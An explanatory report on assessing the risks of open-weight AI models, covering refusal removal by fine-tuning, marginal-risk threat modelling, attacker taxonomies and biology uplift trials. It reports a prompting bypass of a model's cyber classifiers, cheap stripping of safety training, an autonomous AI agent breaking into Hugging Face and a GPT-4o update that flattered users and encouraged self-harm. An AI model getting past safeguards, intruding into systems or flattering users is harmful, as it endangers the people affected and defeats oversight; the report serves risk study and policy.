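# Judging the safety of open-weight AI models: measurement, threat models and standards

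## What changes when a model's weights are public

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that its developer controls, and people use it through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model). Both kinds can write code, answer questions about chemistry or search a program for security flaws. The developer of a closed-weight model can monitor, correct and withdraw it after people start using it, but the developer of an open-weight model gives up most of that control at release. The case for releasing an open-weight model therefore has to rest on evidence gathered beforehand.

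### Weights, fine-tuning and tampering

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that hold what it has learned. A large model has billions of them, and the biggest have trillions. During training, a program repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that the model gets better at predicting enormous amounts of text. The software that runs the weights is short by comparison, so a person with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without any further help from the developer. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Someone who downloads a model's weights can use it without repeating the spending on its development.

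People often call these models "open source", but the label is usually wrong because most releases include the weights without the training data and code. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The distinction matters a good deal to researchers who want to reproduce a model, but hardly matters for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter one.

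Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which takes far less data and computing power than the original training. A company might fine-tune a model to draft legal documents or take medical notes. Developers also use further training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Because these refusals are learned through training, they are fragile, and more training can remove them.

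A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use, such as a trained refusal, a content filter or the removal of dangerous material from the training data. Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal workings after release. Researchers have studied fine-tuning most, but people can also delete parts of a network, merge two models or steer a model's internal activity while it runs. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that well-meaning users can accidentally damage a model's safety training by fine-tuning the model on harmless data, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

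### Which controls survive publication

In June and July 2026, Anthropic used nearly every control that a closed-weight developer has. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block apparent help with cyberattacks. Amazon researchers found a prompting technique that bypassed them. On June 12 the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and restored access on July 1.

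Anthropic argues that the bypass exposed little, because weaker models could find the same software flaws. Even if that is true, the suspension and the repair were possible only because the model ran on computers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month.

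| Control | Behind an interface | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Users can try to prompt their way past them | They come with the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them |
| Content filters | The developer runs them on every request | The developer can supply them, and the user can switch them off |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for patterns of abuse | The developer cannot see private copies in use |
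| Identity checks and bans | The developer can turn a customer away | Private copies need no account |
| Patches | A fix reaches every user at once | A fix reaches only those who install it |
| Withdrawal | Access ends | New downloads become harder, and existing copies keep working |

Several of these controls keep some value after release. Filters that any determined user can disable still protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. Other companies can also build these filters into their products. Taking a model off the main download sites slows its spread and stops many casual users from getting it. Licence terms are weaker. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although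 the licence forbade it.

The safeguards that survive best are those the developer builds into the weights. How well they survive depends on their tamper resistance, meaning the effort, data and computing it takes to undo them. AISI's researchers rate filtering training data among the most important techniques because a model that never learned something has no hidden knowledge for a tamperer to unlock.

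Closed models have safety problems too. Anthropic writes that probably no AI model can be made fully robust against bypasses, and its new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. Closed weights can also leak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025, but a thief would have a more capable model than most open ones, and the developer could not recall it.

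Many people cannot run a large model even after its weights are published. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a model that is available and one that people can use. By their early-2025 estimate, running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model locally took at least eight specialised chips, which cost $200,000 before servers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that misuse of the largest models is a risk mainly from well-resourced actors. That is probably right about people who run the models themselves, but the price of hardware is a weak safeguard, because users can rent computing by the hour and developers often publish smaller models trained to imitate the large one. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, adds that one operator with enough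 hardware could remove a large model's refusals and sell access to anybody with an account.

### What openness is good for

Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, benefited from public weights when an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 logged actions and first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an intruder. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours rather than the days it would usually take, and the team did not have to send the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face has an obvious interest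 in open models, but it adds that the experience is no argument against safety measures on hosted ones.

Running a model locally lets people use it on records they are not allowed to send to a third party. It also keeps the version fixed, whereas a hosted model can change without notice. Such changes are awkward for a company that has built a product on the model and worse for a scientist trying to repeat an experiment.

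Safety research depends on open weights more than on any other kind of access. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, in which the AI company Thinking Machines explains the release of its Inkling model, gives the study of refusals as an example. Researchers learned how shallow trained refusals are by examining the internal activity of open models, whereas an API returns only a model's answers. Outsiders with the weights can also check a developer's safety claims, though they cannot retrace the training without the data.

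Public weights also let people adapt models to needs that no large company serves. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Because these systems are small or specialised, they make a good case for openness in general but a much weaker one for publishing a laboratory's most capable model, which is the kind of model that raises concerns about misuse.

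The argument about power does apply at the frontier, because if a few companies hold all the strong models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change regards preventing such concentration as the clearest argument for open models. This benefit is hard to quantify. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models and had to reason from figures for open-source software and open science. Measurements of the benefits of release are therefore scarce, as they are for the risks.

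Users can get some of the benefits of open weights without downloading them. Thinking Machines sells a service that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's computers. It argues that this provides most of the value of openness while still letting the provider monitor use and revoke access. That is plausible for customisation, but the service does not help a farmer without a signal or a security team that must keep its data on its own computers.

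### Four quantities that people confuse

People arguing about whether a model is dangerous often mix up four things: what the model does as released, what it can do after tampering, what a person achieves with it, and what real-world harm follows.

The pilot study in *Guardrails Under Test* shows how differently released and tampered models can behave. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models refused fully in 57% of cases. Two of the 27 were copies whose safety training somebody had stripped out, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Claude, a closed model, and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest, so open models are not always less safe than closed ones as released. But of these two, only Falcon3 has weights that a stranger can change, which can make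 its good score irrelevant. A released model's score also depends heavily on how requests are worded. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers said the same request was for research.

A model that complies with every request may still answer badly, and removing refusals can itself make a model worse. Evaluators therefore measure a tampered model's ability as well as its compliance rate. Thinking Machines tested helpful-only variants of Inkling, which were retrained to comply with requests that the original would refuse. On tests covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the variants performed comparably to existing open-weight models.

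The company reports this as an absence of new "uplift". Strictly, uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than without it, which no test of the model alone can measure. Such tests can overstate uplift, because a person may lack the materials or manual skill, or may not notice which step of an answer is wrong. They can also understate it, because people ask follow-up questions and combine a model with other tools, while many tests allow only one question and one answer. Tech Against Terrorism compared the models' answers with the results of automated web searches, and found that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about weapons that went beyond the public material. This comparison is more informative than a refusal rate, but it doesn't measure how much the answers would help a person.

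The real-world harm from a model depends partly on how many people want to do damage, whether they choose that model, and how well their targets defend themselves. A model that can find software flaws helps attackers break in, but it also helps defenders patch the flaws first, and Thinking Machines calls the net effect uncertain. Harm that has already happened can be hard to trace back to a model. When Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked, it did not know whether the attacker had used an open-weight model or a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed. Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, with links to more than 70 deaths. The count doesn't measure how many of those people would have died anyway, which is much harder to determine.

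### What a release decision asks of the evidence

Tse and colleagues describe open release as one-directional, because a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot close one that is already public. Waiting keeps both options available, though every benefit described above then arrives later or not at all. The damage from a mistaken release may fade as defences improve and better models replace the old one, but copies of the model keep working in the meantime.

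The decision to release weights also covers every version that anyone later makes from them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore calls for worst-case assessments that include malicious fine-tuning, or further training meant to draw out the most harmful capability. Few developers do this, and Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models contain no tampering tests. They also note that a little fine-tuning, or giving a model longer to reason, can raise its performance well above what the developer advertised. Evaluators can only try the methods known today, but the weights will still be available when someone finds a more effective one.

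Uncertainty is a bigger problem for open releases than for closed ones. A company that runs its own model can start with a guess about the risks, watch for abuse and tighten its filters. Once the weights are public, the developer loses most of that feedback and most of its ability to act on it. It therefore has to rely more on testing before release, which Thinking Machines calls an "imperfect but essential proxy" for what a model can do in the real world. The company released Inkling after concluding that the model's marginal risk, the risk it added to what people could already do with existing models, was unlikely to be material. Thinking Machines does not settle how much evidence a more capable model should require, or how uncertainty should count in the decision.

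## Stating who could do what harm

A developer who says a release adds little risk needs to have in mind a particular harm, the people who might cause it, and what they could do without the model. Early arguments over open weights often left these out. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) proposed asking how much open models increase risk compared with closed models or older tools such as search engines. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) turned this comparison into a six-step analysis adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The analysis measures marginal risk, which can be large despite its name. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus on judging openness this way.

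### The six steps

An analyst begins by identifying the threat, which means stating the kind of misuse, who would carry it out, and how. "Cyberattack" is too broad, because writing malware and searching code for flaws have different defences. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two narrower cases, automatically searching for software flaws and making sexual images of real people without their consent.

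The next item is the existing risk, meaning the harm that happens without open models. Attackers had long used free toolkits such as Metasploit and fuzzers, which are programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks. People had made fake sexual images in Photoshop, and users of one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 with cruder machine learning.

The third step covers existing defences. Companies protect their networks in layers and pay outsiders who report flaws. Defences against fake sexual images are mostly takedowns by the platforms where people share them.

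The analyst can ask what risk open models add only in the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the search for software flaws. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably tell attackers from security staff. For sexual images, however, the evidence was clear. People had fine-tuned open models to depict specific individuals, non-experts could use the resulting models, and there were real victims.

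The fifth step is to assess how easily defenders could respond. They can run the same models on their own code to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Image models are harder to counter because many run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them spreading. Platforms and police can still act against specialised versions and the images themselves.

Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. They based the low rating on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would use them. That assumption needs checking again because the rating dates from early 2024, well before an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face.

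Kapoor and colleagues also graded one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse, according to how fully it covered each step.

| Misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing (personalised scam emails) | Full | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Cyberattack | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent |
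| Disinformation | Full | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Full |
| Biological weapons | Full | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Voice-cloning scams | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Non-consensual sexual images | Full | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Child sexual abuse material | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

Most of the studies described a threat well but did not show that open models made it worse. The disinformation study found that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it left out the cost of running fake accounts and evading moderators, which is probably larger. The biological study, based on a 2023 hackathon at MIT, did not compare the models with what people can find on the internet. Only Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff's 2023 study of child sexual abuse material gave a complete analysis. It established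 a baseline, finding that under 1% of the material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, and it traced most of the computer-generated material to the open Stable Diffusion models.

A poor grade does not mean a study was wrong, and one study cannot represent a whole field. But the gap remained in 2026, when Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations did not systematically compare models with existing alternatives, and Casper and colleagues still called the additional risk from open weights unclear.

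### Marginal risk as a sum

Kapoor and colleagues give no formula, but their steps fit one:

Marginal risk = Σᵢ (Nᵢ × Δpᵢ × Hᵢ) − D

The sum runs over types of actor, labelled i. N is the number of actors of that type who would try in a year, Δp is how much the release changes each one's chance of success, and H is the average harm from a success. D is the harm that defenders avert because of the release, either by using the model or by strengthening their defences in response. D excludes existing defences because they already lower the attacker's chance of success.

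The numbers in the following example are invented. A developer is considering the release of a model that helps people break into company networks.

| Actor (invented figures) | Number trying per year | Chance of success, before and after release | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 1% → 2% | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Criminal groups | 200 | 30% → 35% | $2 million | $20 million |
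| State teams | 5 | 80% → 81% | $100 million | $5 million |

The added harm comes to $30 million. If defenders avert $12 million, the marginal risk is $18 million a year.

Doubling any one factor in a row doubles that row, so the most important factor to measure is a poorly known one in a large row. Here, that is how much the model changes criminal groups' chance of success. Suppose police records indicate that there are between 100 and 400 groups, while the evidence about the model is consistent with any increase in their chance of success from 0 to 20 percentage points. Varying the number of groups across its range moves the estimate from $8 million to $38 million. Varying the increase in their chance of success moves it from minus $2 million, a slight net benefit from release, to $78 million. The developer should therefore spend its testing budget on measuring what the model adds for experienced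 criminals, even though novices are easier to recruit for a study.

The result also depends on the baseline. If a similar open model is already available and the new one adds only one percentage point for criminal groups, the marginal risk falls to $2 million, even though the new model is as capable as before. OpenAI relied on a comparison with existing models when it released gpt-oss. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises that approach as a "moving target", tied to the company's internal frameworks and applied without outside oversight. A series of releases can add up to a large risk even if each one adds little risk over the previous one.

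### Describing the attacker

Each row of the sum needs a definition of the actor, and developers' definitions are mostly vague. Zhang (2026) surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Magic's policy describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Other developers write "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the terms, and the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published little on the subject. Two laboratories can therefore both report how much a model adds to what a "novice" can do, yet mean quite different people.

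Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes an attacker by six attributes with 29 tiers between them.

| Attribute | Lowest to highest tier | What an evaluator would change |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing tools → makes breakthroughs in AI | Try simple prompts for a basic user, and fine-tuning or added software tools for an expert |
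| Prior domain knowledge | None → intuitive mastery | Supply the steps the attacker would already know |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a tiny cluster → an institution of 100 or more | Run several sessions and divide the work between people |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources → large dedicated facilities | Justify the match between the test's equipment and the attacker's |
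| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 → over $10 million | Give the test a comparable budget |
| Time horizon | Under a day → over six months | Allow time to learn the setup before measuring performance |

Zhang built the categories using an established method from information systems research. He asked which capacities would help someone cause harm with AI, then used theory and data to revise the categories until they stopped changing. He drew the attributes from two RAND reports, an analysis of how to deter weapons of mass destruction, and Lockheed Martin's description of the stages of a cyberattack.

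The evidence for the tiers is uneven in quality. The money tiers draw on forty jihadist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The time tiers combine how long terrorists planned their attacks with how long hackers stayed inside a network before anyone noticed. These are different phases of an operation, and Zhang treats both as rough proxies.

Two of Zhang's examples show why the detail matters. Both attackers could be described as "moderately capable", but they call for different tests. The first is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology, working alone with little money, who already knows the science. Testing a model's recall of facts would reveal little about what it adds for this person, so Zhang suggests testing whether it helps PhD-level participants with planning. The second is a criminal group of five that has money and technical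 skill but knows little about its targets. For this group, the evaluator should test over several sessions whether the model speeds up research on a target.

The tiers are still hard to apply. Zhang describes the student as having minimal experience beyond consumer AI tools, which matches the lowest technical tier, but assigns the second tier, which is for people who run their own models. With an open-weight release, someone in the second tier can run the downloaded weights, while someone in the lowest tier has to find a host. The tiers also combine into 12,500 possible profiles, far more than anyone could test. The Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai use only four tiers of actor. No taxonomy gives the number of people who fit a profile and would attack, which is among the hardest inputs to estimate for biological weapons.

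### Greenblatt's estimate for biological weapons

A release decision depends on benefits as well as marginal risk, but Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh one against the other or to account for the downsides of keeping a model closed. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) tried to weigh risks against benefits for models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt was responding to Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out this ability in Claude Opus 4.

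Greenblatt estimates that releasing such models openly would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if nobody released such a model openly and closed models had good safeguards. Most years would pass without a disaster, and the average comes mainly from a small chance of a pandemic that kills millions. He thinks open release would raise the annual chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points.

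Those two inputs give a lower total than Greenblatt's. An increase of 0.1 points times 30 million deaths is 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching his 100,000 takes an increase of about 0.33 points or some weight on worse outcomes. He does mention one such outcome, in which a publicised attack inspires others.

He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Open release would have to raise GDP by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than offering the same model through an interface to match that damage, and he doubts that it would.

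Greenblatt still concludes that the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, because he worries more about AI systems taking control from humanity. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. He thinks open weights reduce that danger by helping safety researchers outside AI companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

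If Greenblatt is right about the stakes, even a tiny benefit from open release can outweigh the harm. A fifth of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so reducing expected deaths by one part in 16,000 would offset a year's 100,000 deaths. But he does not estimate how much open weights reduce expected deaths, and someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely could accept his death toll and still oppose release. He would not campaign for or against releasing models at this level. He expects open release to become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research or can copy themselves and survive without human help.

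*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how many deaths AI-assisted bioterrorism could cause. Righetti, a researcher at the nonprofit GovAI, modelled only attacks by individuals and very small groups. He assumed that AI enabled a further 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan. Under these assumptions, and with no new safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

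That is roughly an eighth of Greenblatt's figure for a narrower set of attackers. The 90% range for total deaths in the AI scenario is very wide, from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. In Righetti's inputs, most of the additional people who could make the virus are graduates, whose number rises from 200,000 to 2.2 million. The number of laboratory biologists with PhDs who could make it doubles, from 30,000 to 60,000.

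Several replies to Greenblatt's post dispute the number of attackers. One commenter argued that terrorists already ignore many cheap ways to do enormous damage. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* similarly points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Greenblatt agreed that potential bioterrorists are few, but answered that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to support the low probabilities he uses. That seems right, though it means his estimate depends on a number nobody can observe well. Another commenter estimated that ordinary epidemics and pandemics cause 2.36 million expected deaths a year, which would make Greenblatt's figure an increase of about 4%.

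Other replies concern states such as North Korea, which could fine-tune an openly released model but probably could not build one. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats that kind of danger as more central than terrorism. In the formula, this danger would combine very few actors with enormous harm.

The strongest objection to Greenblatt's conclusion concerns the benefits of open weights. One commenter said that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish small models, keep the most capable ones closed and still preserve most of the research value. Greenblatt conceded that the benefit was quite uncertain, but expected researchers to move to somewhat bigger models.

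### Who has to prove what

For most kinds of misuse there is even less evidence than this, so the conclusion depends on what people assume when evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues advise policymakers to consider further measures if the marginal risk proves significant once the uncertainty has shrunk. Critics can fairly object that this puts the burden of proof on those who warn. The developer has the model, the test results and the money, yet outsiders have to demonstrate a harm before it happens, and the developer can publish the weights in the meantime.

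Reassuring findings can also go out of date quickly. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, describes a December 2024 review by researchers from Stanford, MIT and elsewhere that found no immediate biological risk from the language models of the time. By April 2025 OpenAI had concluded that its models were approaching its "high" level of risk.

Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this, warning in a summary of the paper that little marginal risk today does not rule out risk later. Their six steps also specify what to compare but not who must do it, so a regulator could require the developer to complete all six before release. Özcan and colleagues would go further and make openness depend on demonstrated safety.

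A strict demand for proof of safety is impossible to meet. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Requiring such proof would block every capable open model, including those whose benefits exceed their risks. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, found the evidence too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended monitoring. Monitoring makes sense for a government that can change its rules later, but it is less useful to a developer that has to decide whether to release a model.

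A better arrangement would have the developer pay for the comparison and count the uncertainty in the result as part of the risk. In the invented example above, a best guess of five extra percentage points for criminal groups gave a marginal risk of $18 million. If every value from 0 to 20 points is equally likely, the average is 10 points and the expected harm is $38 million. A developer that reported only its best guess would understate that harm by more than half.

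## Measuring whether a model helps a novice in biology

For biological weapons, one of the hardest numbers to estimate in the marginal-risk formula is Δp, the amount a release adds to each attacker's chance of success. Nobody can measure it directly, but researchers can have people do a harmless version of the work, let some of them use a model, and compare the groups' results. So far, models have helped novices a great deal with problems on a screen. The largest trial in a real laboratory found no clear benefit, but it was too small to rule out a sizeable one.

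### A hackathon with no control group

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2023 hackathon at MIT where seventeen people pretended to be bioterrorists for one to three hours. They asked two versions of Llama-2-70B, then the largest open-weight model, how to obtain the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. The researchers chose that virus partly because most people now have some immunity to it. The participants ranged from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and they were told to make their bad intentions obvious.

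One version was the model as Meta released it. Outside developers had spent about $200 fine-tuning the other to answer anything, and the organisers had trained it further on virology papers. The original almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. The organisers then checked the chat logs against a private list of the key facts an attacker would need. No participant had collected enough of them, though one came very close. When the organisers themselves asked the altered model about the missing facts, it could supply all of them.

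This was good evidence that removing refusals was cheap and effective, but poor evidence of uplift, because no group used the internet alone. Gopal and colleagues write that online resources and scientific papers already contain enough information to map out several routes to the virus. A participant who learned a key fact from the model might have found it just as quickly with a search engine. The organisers' follow-up questions aren't good evidence of uplift either, because the organisers, unlike a novice, knew what to ask.

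### RAND compares models with the internet

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a study in which the policy research organisation RAND compared teams that had an AI model and the internet with teams that had only the internet. Twelve teams of three people wrote plans for a biological attack. RAND assigned three teams to each of four scenarios. One team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Eight experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility, and RAND combined the two scores with a geometric mean, so a plan weak in either respect scored low overall.

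Plans written with the internet alone averaged 3.52, and plans written with a model averaged 3.30. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and the experts rated none of the plans satisfactory.

RAND concluded that planning such an attack lay beyond what the models of the time could assist with. Twelve teams are too few to support that. RAND's published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the effect of having a model that runs from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, and 0.8 points would be a real improvement on a score of 3.5. Who was on a team also mattered more than whether it had a model. An extra team, skilled at getting around refusals, had the highest score, 5.24, but RAND attributes this to the team's reading of academic papers rather than to the model. That team also skipped the formal review that lowered the other scores by over half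 a point on average. Two further teams, the closest to novices in the study, had little knowledge of biology or AI and averaged 1.69. RAND ran no similar team without a model, so their uplift is unknown.

The study also provides little evidence about open-weight models, whose refusals anyone can remove, because the models it tested still had their safeguards. One refused so many questions that its users went back to Google.

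OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a similar exercise with biology experts and students. GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift, too small to be conclusive. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the limitations of both studies made them more useful as guides to future research than as definitive findings. That was a fair reading at the time, and both studies are now mainly of historical interest.

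### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A written plan does not show whether its author could carry it out. The research group Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025, with a trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It is the largest and longest in-person randomised trial in this field, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

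The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which makes the trial more relevant to open-weight models than RAND's study. Over eight weeks the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI models, but no protocols or help from staff.

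Participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was completing the cell, DNA and virus tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters to models multiplying it by about 2.6.

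Other measures looked better for the models. Of the participants with model access, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. Model users also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They describe this as a modest benefit. That is probably the best guess, but the range includes no effect, and because they chose this analysis after seeing the data, it deserves less weight than one fixed beforehand.

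### How many novices a trial needs

Active Site's trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12% and 27%, which were also too high.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

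n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The value of z₁ depends on how often the researchers will accept a false alarm, and z₂ on how sure they want to be of catching a real effect. Active Site chose a 5% one-sided false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detection, which makes z₁ 1.645, z₂ 1.282 and (z₁ + z₂)² 8.56. With the success rates the researchers planned for, the formula gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 they chose.

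Now suppose that 5% of people succeed unaided and that a model doubles this to 10%:

n = 8.56 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05² ≈ 471

The trial would need about 940 people, six times as many as took part. If each spent 156 hours in the laboratory, as Active Site's schedule allowed, the total would be nearly 150,000 hours. With only 76 people per group, the model would have to raise success from 5% to about 20% for the trial to have a 90% chance of showing a significant effect. If only 1% succeeded unaided, detecting a doubling would take about 2,500 people per group.

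Researchers can reduce this problem by counting partial progress, since far more people reach the early steps. Hong and colleagues argue that someone who gets further in eight weeks is more likely to finish eventually. That is reasonable, but it is an assumption about people who did not finish.

### Bad advice or unpractised hands

A common explanation for the weak result is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. The trial offers some support for this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because videos show how to do the work by hand. Between the second week and the eighth, model users became less convinced that the models were helping them. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

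The models also gave a lot of wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on choosing which pieces to join, a step of the DNA task that a person can do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 model users who requested materials for the task, the original analysis counted 56 as choosing correctly. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 were using a wrong combination and four more were using a wrong method.

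That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did. That is 41% of the 29, but only 21% of all 56. The 29 may have been more careful than the other participants, so better advice might not have raised the others' success rate to 41%. Even so, the reanalysis makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

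Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Results from Active Site's control group, who had only the internet for help, partly support this. More than half of them learned to grow cells, which students traditionally learn from a mentor. But only five of the 76 completed all three core tasks, even with the equipment and materials supplied.

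### Newer models, open weights and trained people

Active Site's results came out in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. Participants had access to GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial, for only the last two weeks. A developer deciding on a release in late 2026 is dealing with models newer than any the participants used.

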